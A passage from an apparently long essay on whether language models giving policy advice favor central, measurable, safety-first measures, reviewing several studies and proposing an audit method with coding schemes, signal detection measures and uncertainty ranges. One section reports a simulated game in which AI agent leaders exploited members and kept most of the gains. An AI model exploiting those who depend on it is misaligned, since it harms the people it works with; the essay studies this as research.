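| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert | No city | 2 of 10 | 0.13 | 34 of 60 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert | No city | 6 of 10 | 0.33 | 40 of 60 |
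| The two experts | No city | 4 of 10 | 0.07 | 32 of 60 |

The two experts agreed with each other hardly more than chance would predict, so a model's disagreement with either of them means little. GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert more than the Johannesburg expert did, but it matched the South Bend expert's first choice in only two more scenarios. The models may agree with each other more than the experts do. Apart from the smallest one, they made the same first choice in about 70% to 80% of the city scenarios, compared with 40% for the experts, though on a different set of scenarios.

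Le Coz and colleagues labeled each option with the capabilities it would restore, using philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten human capabilities. The experts' first choices often aimed to restore practical reason, for example through skills training or a share in decisions, or affiliation, for example through peer support. GPT-4.1 more often chose options that protected life, health and physical safety. For people living in vehicles in South Bend, the expert preferred grants to help them move into stable rooms, while GPT-4.1 preferred a monitored parking lot.

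Le Coz and colleagues describe this as a bias toward "scalable, safety-first interventions." Their labels support the safety part well, but none records whether a policy is scalable. Deaths and injuries are easier to count than a sense of belonging, so the priority on safety is some evidence for a preference for measurable aims. But a model could also put survival first because it matters more. Safety also doesn't always go with central control. Faced with an open-air drug market, the Johannesburg expert chose a surge in policing. GPT-4.1 ranked that option last and chose a supervised consumption site because it would save more lives.

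The test also couldn't reveal much of the local knowledge that models lack. GPT-4.1 wrote nearly all the scenarios and options, based on one scenario that the researchers had written with experts' advice. If a Johannesburg outreach worker had an idea that isn't in the model's training data, it probably wasn't among the four choices.

The paper recommends calibrating models with local experts but doesn't test this. Instead, the researchers added two sentences to the prompt for the four models not made by OpenAI, telling them that the scenario was set in Johannesburg and to take the location into account. The models' first choices then generally matched the Johannesburg expert's more often, even in scenarios that already described the city. The reminder seems to have made the models use more of what they knew or had just read. But the comparison relies on one expert's opinion, and another Johannesburg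 expert might have disagreed.

Le Coz and colleagues also simulated three Barcelona decisions for which GPT-4.1's choice had differed from the local expert's. In the simulation, 80 agents tried to meet needs such as food, shelter and friendship over about two months. The model's policies generally met the needs of the homeless agents slightly better than the expert's. This is weak evidence that the model's policies were better, because the estimates of how much each policy would help came from another language model, DeepSeek-R1. Two months is also a short time to see benefits from the training and community ties that the experts tended to favor.

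### Ranking households in St. Louis

Caseworkers can use a good deal of discretion in deciding which household gets the next available apartment. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could make these decisions. They first gave eight models a task that 458 members of the public had done in an earlier study. For each of ten pairs of households, the model had to send one to transitional housing, which is scarce and comes with long-term support, and the other to an emergency shelter. Given only basic facts about each household, neither the models nor the people followed a consistent principle from pair to pair. When the models saw only predictions of who would become homeless again, seven of the eight consistently favored the household at lower risk.

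The second task used confidential questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St. Louis. The researchers couldn't send these to a company's servers, so they ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, on their own computers. Both are far weaker than the models officials can use today. Each model judged about 40% of all pairs of households, and an algorithm turned its choices into a complete ranking. The researchers ran the procedure twice.

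Two rankings by the same model often had little in common, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.25 for Llama and 0.03 to 0.48 for DeepSeek. The rankings also had little relation to the two scores that St. Louis has used. One is the VI-SPDAT, a short questionnaire on topics such as housing history and health that over 1,000 North American communities have adopted. The other measures medical frailty. The rankings' correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.22 with the VI-SPDAT and from −0.03 to 0.16 with the frailty score.

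Instability explains only part of this. If each run combines a stable ranking with independent random error, its correlation with any outside ranking can't be much higher than the square root of the correlation between runs. For DeepSeek's rankings of single adults, that limit is √0.48, or about 0.69, but the actual correlations with the VI-SPDAT were 0.12 and 0.07. DeepSeek therefore ranked single adults somewhat consistently, but in a different order from the VI-SPDAT. For young people, the limit is only about 0.16, so there was hardly a stable ranking to compare.

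Pokharel and colleagues then checked how well each ranking predicted who had received intensive help. They measured the probability that a household that received help ranked above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance level. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored about 0.69, Llama about 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. The margins of error for the VI-SPDAT and Llama overlap. For families and young people, every ranking, including the official ones, scored between 0.5 and 0.57.

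### Missing knowledge or flawed scores

The models might have disagreed with the caseworkers because the models lacked local knowledge. A caseworker may have met the family and may know which landlord will accept them. In earlier research that Pokharel and colleagues cite, caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households, and those households gained more from it. This suggests the caseworkers knew something the official scores left out. But those scores also predicted the caseworkers' decisions poorly, and many decisions depend on which apartments are free that week. Unlike van der Ven's chatbots, which gave local knowledge little space, these models had only what was in the questionnaires.

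Critics say that the VI-SPDAT is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complex needs. It is also a clear example of legibility, because it turns a person's history into a number. American federal policy requires communities to consider vulnerability when they allocate housing, and the score is one way to show that they have. A model that reproduced the scores perfectly would be following a measurable standard, whether or not that standard was good.

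A third possibility is that the models may have ranked households by something other than vulnerability. The prompt asked which household to prioritize for transitional housing and didn't say that the most vulnerable should come first. Most of the models in the first task favored lower-risk households when the risk was shown. If Llama also favored lower-risk households when given the questionnaires, its rankings would correlate negatively with the VI-SPDAT score, and all six correlations were negative. This is only a conjecture, since Llama 3 8B wasn't among the models in the first task.

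We can't tell which explanation is right from records of who received help. Records of who was still housed two years later would be more useful, because they could show whether the caseworkers, the scores or the models had identified the people who would benefit most from help. The instability is a failure under any of these explanations, because two families with the same questionnaires shouldn't swap places when somebody runs the program again.

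### Simulated institutions

Simulations can show how models use power over many rounds, which a single answer can't. In *Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models* (2025), Zeng, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a public institution in a simulation of European land use. It had to keep meat production at its starting level while demand rose for 70 years. Its only tool was a tax, which it could change in steps from −5 to +5.

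The researchers compared the results with a simulation with no policy and with a sequence of tax changes optimized by a search algorithm. When GPT-4 gave its reasons before acting, the gap between production and the target peaked at roughly 100% to 120%, compared with about 140% without a policy. GPT-4 reached the target only after demand had stopped rising. The optimized policy stayed much closer to the target throughout, but its tax rate jumped in ways few governments would attempt. GPT-4 usually made small changes and sometimes waited for the market to respond to the last one.

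These results can't show that models prefer taxes, because taxes were the only tool GPT-4 had. The researchers also chose the numerical target, gave one institution control, and scheduled the revisions, so the simulation can't show a preference for central, measurable or adaptive policy either.

It does show how an institution that relies on one number can go wrong. When production first rose above the target, GPT-4 attributed the rise to its own earlier tax cut. The main cause was rising demand, but GPT-4 had no access to the demand figures. Zeng and colleagues had removed them because it kept confusing meeting the target with meeting demand. An official who watched only the shelter count could make the same mistake by blaming a new program for a rise in homelessness caused by higher rents.

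In *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026), thirty copies of GPT-6 Luna played a game in which each could act alone or join a group under a leader, called a center. A group of any size had a fixed cost of 1 per round, split equally among its members. Compared with acting alone, a member of a group of m therefore saved 1 − 1/m but lost 0.6 by giving up control, so joining was worthwhile only in groups of three or more.

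A leader could also take 0.4 per round from a member, who would then leave at the next opportunity. Losing one member of a group of m raised the leader's share of the cost by 1/(m − 1) − 1/m, which is 1/42 in a group of seven and 1/56 in a group of eight, so a departure hurt the leader less in a larger group. With the other settings used, the threat of leaving should deter a leader only in groups of up to seven. Dividing thirty agents into groups that small would take at least five groups.

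The researchers ran the game ten times, for 20 periods each. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups of three to seven agents existed at once. This happened in 55 of the 100 periods in runs that began with one leader over everybody, and in 62 of the 100 in runs that began with no leader. The groups didn't last. They grew, sometimes to 14 members, then lost members whom the leader had exploited, and formed again.

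The agents therefore repeatedly formed several centers of authority, which Ostrom and others called polycentric governance, without being ordered to. But the payoffs rewarded groups, and exploitation drove members out, so this shows how the agents behaved under incentives, not what policies they would recommend. Having several centers also didn't protect members much. In the runs that began with no leader, leaders kept about 92% of the gains from cooperation. In the runs that began with one, they took more than all of the gains, leaving the other members worse off on average than if they had acted alone.

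### Evidence from use in government

None of these studies audits policy advice that a government received from a model. The closest is probably *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), in which GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3 wrote recommendations for public agencies based on evidence in reports. Subject experts rated most of the recommendations as actionable, but the ratings covered qualities such as relevance and coherence, not who would hold power under the proposals.

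Governments do use language models for other work. Ke and colleagues mention "AI civil servants" that correct document formatting and assign tasks to departments. Pokharel and colleagues cite a newspaper report about an AI ban in Victoria, Australia, after a child protection worker used ChatGPT in a court case. According to *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, drafting is perhaps what models currently do best in policymaking. A model that writes the first draft of a housing strategy can influence which options officials discuss, even if nobody asks for its recommendation.

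*From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026) suggests how such drafts might differ from people's. A model and human respondents described the same policy initiatives for a survey. On average, the model identified at least one of the respondents' policy instruments for 85% of the initiatives and at least one of their target groups for 95%. But the respondents' descriptions were generally shorter and gave more context, while the model's often had more procedural detail. When asked for a policy's objectives, the model sometimes listed the steps for carrying it out, whereas respondents described broader aims.

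The model worked from web text, so it may only have been repeating what ministries publish. A mayor who relied on its summary of the neighborhood scheme might learn about application forms and reporting dates, but not that the city set up the scheme because people kept leaving the dormitories.

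## How to test the claim directly

Researchers could test the whole claim mostly with existing methods, by scoring advice separately on each of the claim's four parts. They would also need policy cases with good evidence about which level of government does better, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a preference for central action was a mistake.

### Scoring each recommendation

Coders should score each recommendation separately, counting as a recommendation any one action that somebody should take. A model's reply to the mayor may contain ten, and one label for the whole reply could miss a proposal for a national database if the other nine are about consulting residents. The prompt should also ask which recommendation the mayor ought to adopt first, so that researchers can analyze that one separately.

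| Question | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| Who acts? | State, market, community, a stated mixture, or not stated |
| Who has the final say? | A local, regional, national or international body, or not stated; also whether that body gains power, loses it or neither |
| How measurable is the aim? | 0: nothing to count; 1: something to count; 2: a figure to reach |
| How revisable is the measure? | 0: no planned review; 1: a planned review; 2: a review, and a result that would change the measure |

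The national homelessness target makes the state responsible and gives a national body more power. It scores 2 for measurability and 0 for revisability. The neighborhood scheme makes community groups responsible and gives them more power. It scores 0 for measurability because it doesn't define failure, and 1 for revisability because of the six-monthly meetings. If the groups agreed to end any program that left more than two-thirds of its clients homeless after a year, the scheme would score 2 on both. A single total score would hide these differences.

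The highest score for revisability should be hard to get. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) criticizes the European Union's AI Act for identifying high-risk general-purpose models by a fixed amount of computing, 10²⁵ calculations during training. The paper suggests that the law could have listed criteria that would trigger a new definition. Such a list would score 2. The final act lets the European Commission amend the threshold, but that permission alone would score 0 because it doesn't include a plan to do so.

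### Codes from party manifestos

Political scientists have coded party programs for decades, so their categories are an obvious place to start. The Manifesto Project, whose labels Buyl and colleagues used for political figures, divides a program into single arguments and gives each argument one of 56 codes. Code 301 marks support for decentralization, and code 302 marks support for centralization.

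These two codes would miss most centralizing advice. Under the coding handbook *Content analysing multi-level authority and cultural identity claims* (Volkens, Alonso and Gómez, 2009), a policy goal takes priority over the institutional means of reaching it. If a party wants to put world peace into the constitution, coders file the sentence under peace. By the same rule, a national target for halving homelessness would count as support for welfare or social justice. A model that recommended only national programs could therefore score zero on centralization.

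Code 301 has the opposite problem, because it also covers support for local customs and symbols, which gives no one decision-making power. *Measuring Centre-Periphery Preferences* (Alonso, Gómez and Cabeza, 2013) calls the centralization and decentralization categories "widely used and uninformative" and extends the scheme to measure what Spanish parties want for each level of government.

The handbook's own addition, two extra digits in front of the policy code, is more useful. The first digit is the level of government: 1 for local, 2 for regional, 3 for national, 8 for European and 9 for international. The second is 2 if the argument is for giving that level more authority, 1 if it is for giving it less, and 0 if it is for neither. "The city should open more shelters" would be 10, "the city council should decide how to spend the shelter money" would be 12, and "the ministry should stop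 setting shelters' opening hours" would be 31. An argument that names no level gets 00. An argument for sharing authority among several levels gets 03, which would suit a national framework with local flexibility.

Volkens and colleagues generally have coders record a claim to authority only if the text makes it explicitly. That rule is sensible for party programs but would have to change for advice, which can take a decision away from cities without mentioning authority. A recommendation that every city count its homeless people on the same night does this. Coders should therefore ask who would prevail if a city refused.

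### Adaptive wording around a central measure

A passage from a real policy brief is harder to score than the mayor's two plans. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models turn scientific papers into briefs for policymakers. DeepSeek-V3's brief on one of those papers, by Reuel and Undheim, recommends "government-led 'adaptive committees'" that would draw on rotating experts to review and update AI regulations, for example through biannual revisions.

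The actor is the state. The passage doesn't specify a level of government, so the handbook's code would be 00. But whichever government issues the regulations would keep the final say over everyone they apply to. Experts would only advise, and cities, companies and communities would gain no authority. A coder who was allowed to infer this would mark the measure as central. The passage doesn't mention anything to count, so it scores 0 for measurability. It scores 1 for revisability, because it sets a timetable for revisions but no result that would prompt a change. "Adaptive" describes how often the government would reconsider its rules, and a program that counted words like "adaptive" and "rotating" could easily misclassify the proposal as decentralized.

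The passage is weak evidence of DeepSeek's own preferences, because the task was to summarize a paper. Unlike other researchers, who had proposed putting such committees outside government, Reuel and Undheim want them inside it, with permanent government members who invite outside experts and revision rounds fixed in advance. The proposal's centralized form therefore comes from the paper. DeepSeek added only that the experts would rotate and that the revisions might be biannual.

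Two other models summarized the same paper. A version of Gemma 27B with extra training on policy briefs recommended permanent committees within government agencies. GPT-4o wrote about flexibility and collaboration without proposing a committee, so its brief would look less centralized only because it was vaguer. Wu and colleagues criticize a Gemma 12B brief on fossil fuel subsidies for the same vagueness, because it didn't specify who should do what, when, or how to track success. An audit should therefore report "not stated" as a separate result rather than count it as local.

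Summaries could still provide a useful secondary test if coders scored only what a model added or left out. Wu and colleagues collected 85 papers whose authors had also written policy briefs, and those briefs could serve as a human benchmark. In one of the model briefs they criticize, on financing carbon dioxide removal, Qwen3-8B recommended public or cooperative ownership and cross-border subsidies, which the paper had not proposed. Nobody appears to have counted whether such additions more often centralize or decentralize power.

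### Varying the question

In the main test, each case would be a page describing a problem and the evidence about it, followed by a request for advice. Researchers would then vary four things:

- **The asker's office.** The asker could be a ministry official, a mayor, a neighborhood organizer or nobody in particular, since models often fit their answers to the user.
- **Local detail.** The prompt could include no local detail, a page of relevant local facts, or an equally long page of irrelevant ones. If both pages changed the advice equally, the extra length would be a likelier cause than the local facts.
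- **The order of the options.** Each option should come first half the time.
- **What already exists.** The prompt could describe the arrangement as new, as already under national control, or as already under local control. Using both kinds of existing arrangement keeps a status quo preference from looking like a preference for national government.

That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 versions of each case. A model can answer all of them, each in a new conversation. An expert would remember the case, so each expert should answer only one version of it. Researchers should then compare the expert's answer with the model's answer to the same version.

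Each version needs an open question and, in a separate conversation, a forced choice, because a model's caution may hide its preference when it answers the open question. The forced choice should also separate features that usually go together. If the only options are a national plan with a target and a local plan without one, a model that favors targets will seem to favor central control. Researchers can avoid this by writing eight plans that combine national or local control, a numerical target or none, and a condition for ending the plan or none. They can offer these in pairs of equal length and similar layout. If a model usually picks the national plan when the two plans differ only in whether control is national or local, it favors central control. If it also picks a local plan with a target over a national plan without one, the target influences its choice more than central control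 does.

Coders shouldn't know who wrote an answer, which prompt produced it, or which level of government the evidence favors. Removing names won't hide the author if models write bullet points and experts write paragraphs. Giving people and models the same instructions about length and format would be safer than condensing the human text afterward, as Ke and colleagues did. At the end, researchers can ask the coders to guess which answers came from models. If the coders are right much more often than chance, the blinding failed.

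Simple agreement between two coders can be misleading when one label is common. Suppose both coders use "national" for 70% of recommendations and "local" for 30%. Even if they assigned the labels at random, they would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agreed 80% of the time, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, which is only moderate agreement.

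### Cases that favor central or local action

Researchers need some cases where the evidence favors central action and others where it favors local action, and they should choose these cases before running any model on them.

The American phase-out of leaded gasoline is a well-documented success of central policy. The Environmental Protection Agency began limiting lead in gasoline in the 1970s and tightened the limit sharply in the mid-1980s. A ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996. In national health surveys, Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, although the removal of lead solder from food cans also helped. Central action suited this problem because lead is poisonous everywhere, cars cross city limits, and a refinery supplies many cities. Dispersed knowledge mattered more in deciding how to make the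 cuts. For several years the agency let refiners trade lead allowances, so those that could cut lead cheaply cut more.

Researchers could look to China for cases that favor local action. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies that Chinese governments carried out between 2004 and 2020. They took the policies' names from the annual reports of prefectures, which rank between provinces and counties, and searched about 3.5 million policy documents to find which government used each name first. Local governments started 82% of the policies. Central policies made up about 30% of an average prefecture's policies before 2013 and 42% by 2020. Over the same period, officials stopped winning promotion for inventing policies and began to win it for adopting central ones.

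Luo and colleagues tested the effects only for industrial policies, because these have a clear goal, the growth of a particular industry. One of their measures of how well an industry suits a prefecture uses investment from the ten years before the policy:

suitability = industry's share of investment in the prefecture / industry's share of investment nationwide

If batteries had received 6% of a prefecture's investment and 2% of China's, the score would be 3. The other measure uses local access to the industry's suppliers. On average, central policies promoted industries that were 18% to 22% less suitable for the prefecture than those local policies promoted. The gap was no smaller among policies that offered companies subsidies, so prefectures weren't just repeating central slogans. A policy also led to about 29% more industrial output when the investment score was one standard deviation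 higher.

In one of their examples, wind farms first spread in the northwest, which had strong wind and cheap land. After 2013, central directives pushed them into provinces such as Hunan and Hubei, which had weak wind and too few transmission lines, and some became "ghost wind farms."

Centralization also had a benefit: after 2013, it ended the damage from rivalry between local officials. Those competing for the same promotions had avoided copying one another's policies, even when their prefectures were economically similar. Luo and colleagues roughly estimate that less suitable policies cost 580 billion yuan of industrial output a year, about 4.8 times the 121 billion gained from weaker rivalry.

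The calculation covers only suitability. The central government was more likely than local governments to promote industries that matter for national security or that pollute. A prefecture has little reason to consider how its pollution harms its neighbors. Industrial output is also the government's own measure of success, which is not the same as people's welfare.

An average across thousands of policies doesn't show which option was better in any single case. For the audit, researchers would have to find particular decisions, such as whether to build wind farms in one part of Hunan, and check that the local alternative was better there. They would also have to check who made each decision, because Luo and colleagues call a policy central if the central government started or promoted it, but most central directives let prefectures choose whether and when to take part.

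Each subject should include some cases where the evidence favors a central policy and some where it favors a local one. If all the pollution cases favored central policies and all the industry cases favored local ones, a model could answer correctly by recognizing the subject, without weighing the evidence. Models have also read about famous cases such as leaded gasoline, so researchers should disguise those cases or, as Vivalt did, use research published after a model's training data ended.

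### Separating poor judgment from a lean

In an invented example, a model recommends central action in 80% of the cases where the evidence favors it and in 55% of the cases where the evidence favors local action. Experts recommend it in 75% and 30% of these cases, respectively. The model recommends central action more often in both kinds of case, but the size of the overall difference depends on the mix of cases. If nine in ten cases favored central action, the model would recommend it 7 percentage points more often than the experts. If nine in ten favored local action, the difference would be 23 points.

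Signal detection theory provides two measures that don't depend on the mix of cases. It assumes that each case gives an adviser an impression of how strong the argument for central action is. The impressions form one bell curve for cases that favor central action and another for cases that favor local action. Impressions are stronger on average in the first group, but the curves overlap. The adviser recommends central action whenever the impression is stronger than a certain threshold.

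Let H be the share of central-favoring cases in which the adviser recommends central action, and F the share of local-favoring cases in which the adviser does so. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. Then

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

lean = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

| Adviser | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | Discrimination | Lean |
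|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 55% | 0.842 | 0.126 | 0.72 | −0.48 |
| Experts | 75% | 30% | 0.674 | −0.524 | 1.20 | −0.08 |

Discrimination is the distance between the two curves, and an adviser who can't tell the two kinds of cases apart scores 0. Lean is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. An adviser with a lean of 0 is as likely to recommend central action when it isn't needed as to miss it when it is. A negative lean means the adviser recommends central action on weaker evidence. The experts' threshold is almost at the midpoint, while the model's is about half a standard deviation toward central action. The model is also worse at telling the cases apart.

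The model recommends central action in 55% of the local-favoring cases, compared with the experts' 30%, both because it leans toward central action and because it is worse at telling cases apart. If it had the experts' lean but its own ability to tell cases apart, it would recommend central action in 67% of the central-favoring cases and 39% of the local-favoring ones. Its weaker ability to tell cases apart therefore accounts for about 9 points of the 25-point gap, and its lean for about 16. The two faults may need different remedies. A page of local facts, for example, might help the model tell cases apart without changing its lean.

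A lean of zero is best if both kinds of cases are equally common and both mistakes are equally harmful, but a different lean can be best under other conditions. With the model's level of discrimination, a lean of −0.48 would be ideal for a government that considered a missed central measure about 1.4 times as harmful as an unnecessary one (e^(0.48 × 0.72) ≈ 1.4). In an epidemic, many people would consider a missed measure far more harmful than that. Researchers should therefore ask the experts how harmful each mistake would be, and compare the model's lean with the experts' lean as well as with zero.

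The experts' average may also hide wide disagreement, as it did for the two homelessness experts whose rankings hardly matched. If individual experts' leans ranged from −0.6 to +0.5, the model's −0.48 would fall within the experts' range, though a popular model would repeat that lean in many cities.

### How many cases the test needs

With 30 cases of each kind, the invented results would be too uncertain to show that the model and the experts differ in lean. The standard error of each z value is approximately

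√[p(1 − p) / n] / height of the bell curve at z(p)

where p is the share and n is the number of cases. For the model, this gives 0.26 for z(H) and 0.23 for z(F), so the standard error of its lean is ½ × √(0.26² + 0.23²), or about 0.17. The experts' is about the same. The difference between their leans is 0.41, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.48 either way, so the true difference could be zero.

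A study of that size would detect a real difference of 0.41 only about two times in five. To have an 80% chance, researchers would need about 85 cases of each kind for that difference and about 240 for the difference in discrimination. These figures assume that the model's answers and the experts' answers are unrelated. If the model and the experts tend to get the same cases wrong, somewhat fewer cases would be enough.

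Running the model many times on the same 30 cases wouldn't solve the problem. Repeated runs give a more exact picture of how the model answers those cases, but they add no information about others. The uncertainty in an average rate has two parts:

variance = variation between cases / number of cases + variation between runs / (number of cases × runs per case)

Running each case more times reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs. For the model's 55%, the variance between cases and the variance between runs must add up to 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. If 0.15 of this is between cases and the rest is between runs, one run of each of 30 cases gives a standard error of 9.1 percentage points. With 100 runs of each case, the standard error is still 7.1 points, whereas one run of each of 3,000 different cases would reduce it to 0.9. A researcher who counted the 3,000 repeated answers as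 3,000 different cases would therefore understate the standard error by a factor of nearly eight.

Repeated runs show whether an official who asks twice will get the same advice, so each case is worth running a few times. But neither the runs nor the 72 versions of a prompt count as new cases. Even 85 Chinese industrial policies would be weaker evidence than 85 policies from many countries, because the Chinese policies all come from one political system and rely on the same measures of suitability. Finding about 170 well-documented cases in several countries and subjects, with both kinds in each subject, would probably take far more work than collecting the models' answers.

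## How policy advice should state uncertainty about indirect effects

Even an adviser with no policy bias can mislead a mayor by giving a single confident figure for something nobody knows. This risk is greatest for indirect effects. If a city caps rents, tenants' savings can soon be calculated from their leases, but no record lists the apartments that developers decide not to build. Advice that counts only the savings will make the cap look better than it is.

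### Why responses to policy are hard to predict

In the 1960s and early 1970s, economists used large statistical models of the economy to predict the effects of policies. They estimated from past data how consumers, firms and workers behaved, changed the policy in the model, and calculated the result. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that this procedure was unsound in principle. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behavior that the model treats as fixed.

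One of his examples is inflation. Producers see the price of their own goods rise before they learn that all prices have risen. They mistake part of the general rise for stronger demand for what they sell, and they produce more. In simplified form,

output = normal output + b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. In years when inflation turns out to be 4%, output is 1% above normal, and the data appear to show a dependable trade-off. If the government then aims for 4% every year, people come to expect 4%, the difference between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and output returns to normal while inflation stays higher. The value of b itself shrinks if the general price level becomes more erratic, because producers learn to pay less attention to price rises.

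Lucas accepted that the economists' models forecast well over a few months, but he argued that the features that made them good at this had nothing to do with whether they could evaluate a new policy. Keynesian economists later questioned whether changes in how people behave under a new policy explained much of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, so it would be a mistake to assume that these changes are always large.

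Lucas also concluded that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a rule that the government has announced and people understand, but not how they will respond to a series of surprises. Officials who want to forecast how citizens will respond, he wrote, must take them "into their confidence."

Numerical measures can also become less reliable once policymakers target them. In the 1970s, central banks tried to steer the economy using measures of the money supply. In *goodharts law* (2018), a blog repost of his account, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that many statistical relationships weakened after the oil shock, but that the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any such relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He meant it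 as a joke, but banks can weaken the relationship by inventing new kinds of deposit that the official measure leaves out.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell found the same thing in social programs. He argued that when officials base decisions on a number, people start to distort both the number and the work it is supposed to measure. In an experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much each child's test score rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. By the time an outside evaluator found out, the scores no longer showed what the children had learned, and the lessons had suffered.

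When managers at employment offices rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on those who were easiest to place. A city that pays shelters for each person housed should likewise expect them to pick people who would soon have found a home anyway. Adding a numerical target to a policy therefore creates another indirect effect to predict.

### Ranges instead of single figures

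In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) criticizes analysts who state predictions with more certainty than is credible. In March 2010, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, predicted in a 25-page letter that President Obama's health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The letter gave no range. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, predicted a $562 billion increase, a difference of $700 billion, and also gave no range.

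For the following decade, the office gave what it called a broad range, because people's health, their insurance and doctors' habits might all change. Manski points out that some of those changes could begin soon after the law passed, so it makes little sense to express uncertainty only from the eleventh year.

He explains that conclusions come from data plus assumptions. With the same data, stronger assumptions give a more exact answer, but fewer people have reason to believe it. He recommends starting with the weakest assumptions, reporting the range of results they allow, and then showing how each added assumption narrows that range.

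He and the criminologist Daniel Nagin did this for young offenders in Utah. They asked whether confining offenders in an institution made them more or less likely to reoffend than treating them outside one. Court records show what happened after the sentence each offender received, but not what would have happened after the other one.

As a hypothetical example, suppose judges confine 10% of offenders, and 70% of those confined reoffend, as do 60% of the rest. The two groups of reoffenders make up 7% and 54% of all offenders. If judges confined everyone, the overall rate could be anywhere from 7% to 97%, since none or all of the other 90% might reoffend. If judges confined no one, the rate would be between 54% and 64%, since none or all of the 10% now confined might reoffend. Confining everyone rather than no one could therefore lower reoffending by as much as 57 percentage points (64 − 7)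 or raise it by as much as 43 (97 − 54).

The records alone can't show even the direction of the effect. Manski and Nagin then added assumptions about how judges choose sentences. If judges choose whichever sentence makes reoffending least likely, the Utah data suggest that confining everyone would increase crime. If judges instead confine the offenders at highest risk, the data suggest that it would reduce crime. This is useful to an official, who can ask how Utah's judges decide.

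Manski answers the usual objection, that decision-makers want one number, by arguing that most people make sensible probability estimates when asked and that officials are unlikely to be worse at it. Britain has also managed with ranges. The Bank of England has published probabilities with its inflation forecasts since 1996, and British government agencies that propose legislation must give upper and lower bounds for its costs and benefits along with a central estimate.

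Manski concedes that better information won't necessarily lead a legislature to better decisions, because its members have conflicting aims. Given a range, each side could quote the end that suits it. But in the health care debate, each side did the same with single figures, quoting the one that suited it.

### A rent cap that could help or harm

In an invented example, a rent cap saves a city's tenants $12 million a year. Developers respond by building less, and some landlords sell apartments they used to rent out. The lost supply costs other renters between $2 million and $20 million a year. In millions of dollars,

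net effect = 12 − cost of lost supply

The net effect is therefore between a gain of $10 million and a loss of $8 million a year, and it becomes a loss if lost supply costs more than $12 million. An adviser who used the middle of the cost range, $11 million, would correctly calculate a net gain of $1 million a year. But if the adviser reported only that figure, the mayor wouldn't learn that the cap might do more harm than good.

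Even with a range, the mayor still has to decide. Decision theory rules out any policy that does worse than some alternative in every case, but that excludes neither the cap nor having no cap. A very cautious mayor might choose the option with the better worst case, which is no cap, because its worst outcome is 0 and the cap's is −8. Or she might minimize her largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what she gets and what the best choice would have given her. Her regret could reach 8 with the cap and 10 without it, because she would miss a gain of 10 if the loss from reduced supply were only 2. By this rule she should adopt the cap.

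When two reasonable rules lead to different choices, as they do here, a plan the city can change later becomes more attractive. The table compares ten-year totals in millions of dollars. The totals are based on the assumptions that a review after three years measures the loss correctly, that the cap's effects end when the cap does, and that a trial in a tenth of the city has a tenth of the effect.

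| Plan | Lost supply costs 2 a year | Lost supply costs 20 a year | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Permanent cap | +100 | −80 | 80 |
| Citywide cap that ends after three years if the loss exceeds 12 a year | +100 | −24 | 24 |
| Three-year trial in a tenth of the city, extended citywide if it shows a net gain | +73 | −2.4 | 27 |

Simply adopting the cap seemed reasonable given the single figure of +1. With the range, it seems better to adopt the cap with a review date and a stopping rule, or to try it in one district first. Either plan can be revised, which greatly reduces the largest possible regret.

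The city also needs a rule for ending the cap that is specific enough to apply. If each missing apartment costs renters $20,000 a year, losses reach the $12 million break-even point at 600 missing apartments. The council could decide in advance to end the cap if, after three years, the city has at least 600 fewer rental apartments than expected from growth in similar cities. Because apartments take years to build, the council should also check building permits every year.

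The table overstates how well the stopping rule would work. Ending the cap doesn't immediately supply the apartments that went unbuilt while it was in force, and tenants who have benefited will fight to keep it. A trial starts without a citywide cap, so inertia makes it harder to adopt one rather than harder to end one.

Trials can mislead too, partly for the reason Lucas gave. Landlords who know that a rent cap will end in three years may behave as if it didn't exist. An experiment in New Jersey that guaranteed poor families an income for three years hardly reduced how much people worked, but critics argued that workers had reason to keep jobs they would need again when the payments stopped. A trial in one district can also exaggerate a rent cap's harm to construction, because developers may build a few streets away instead.

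### Planning to revise

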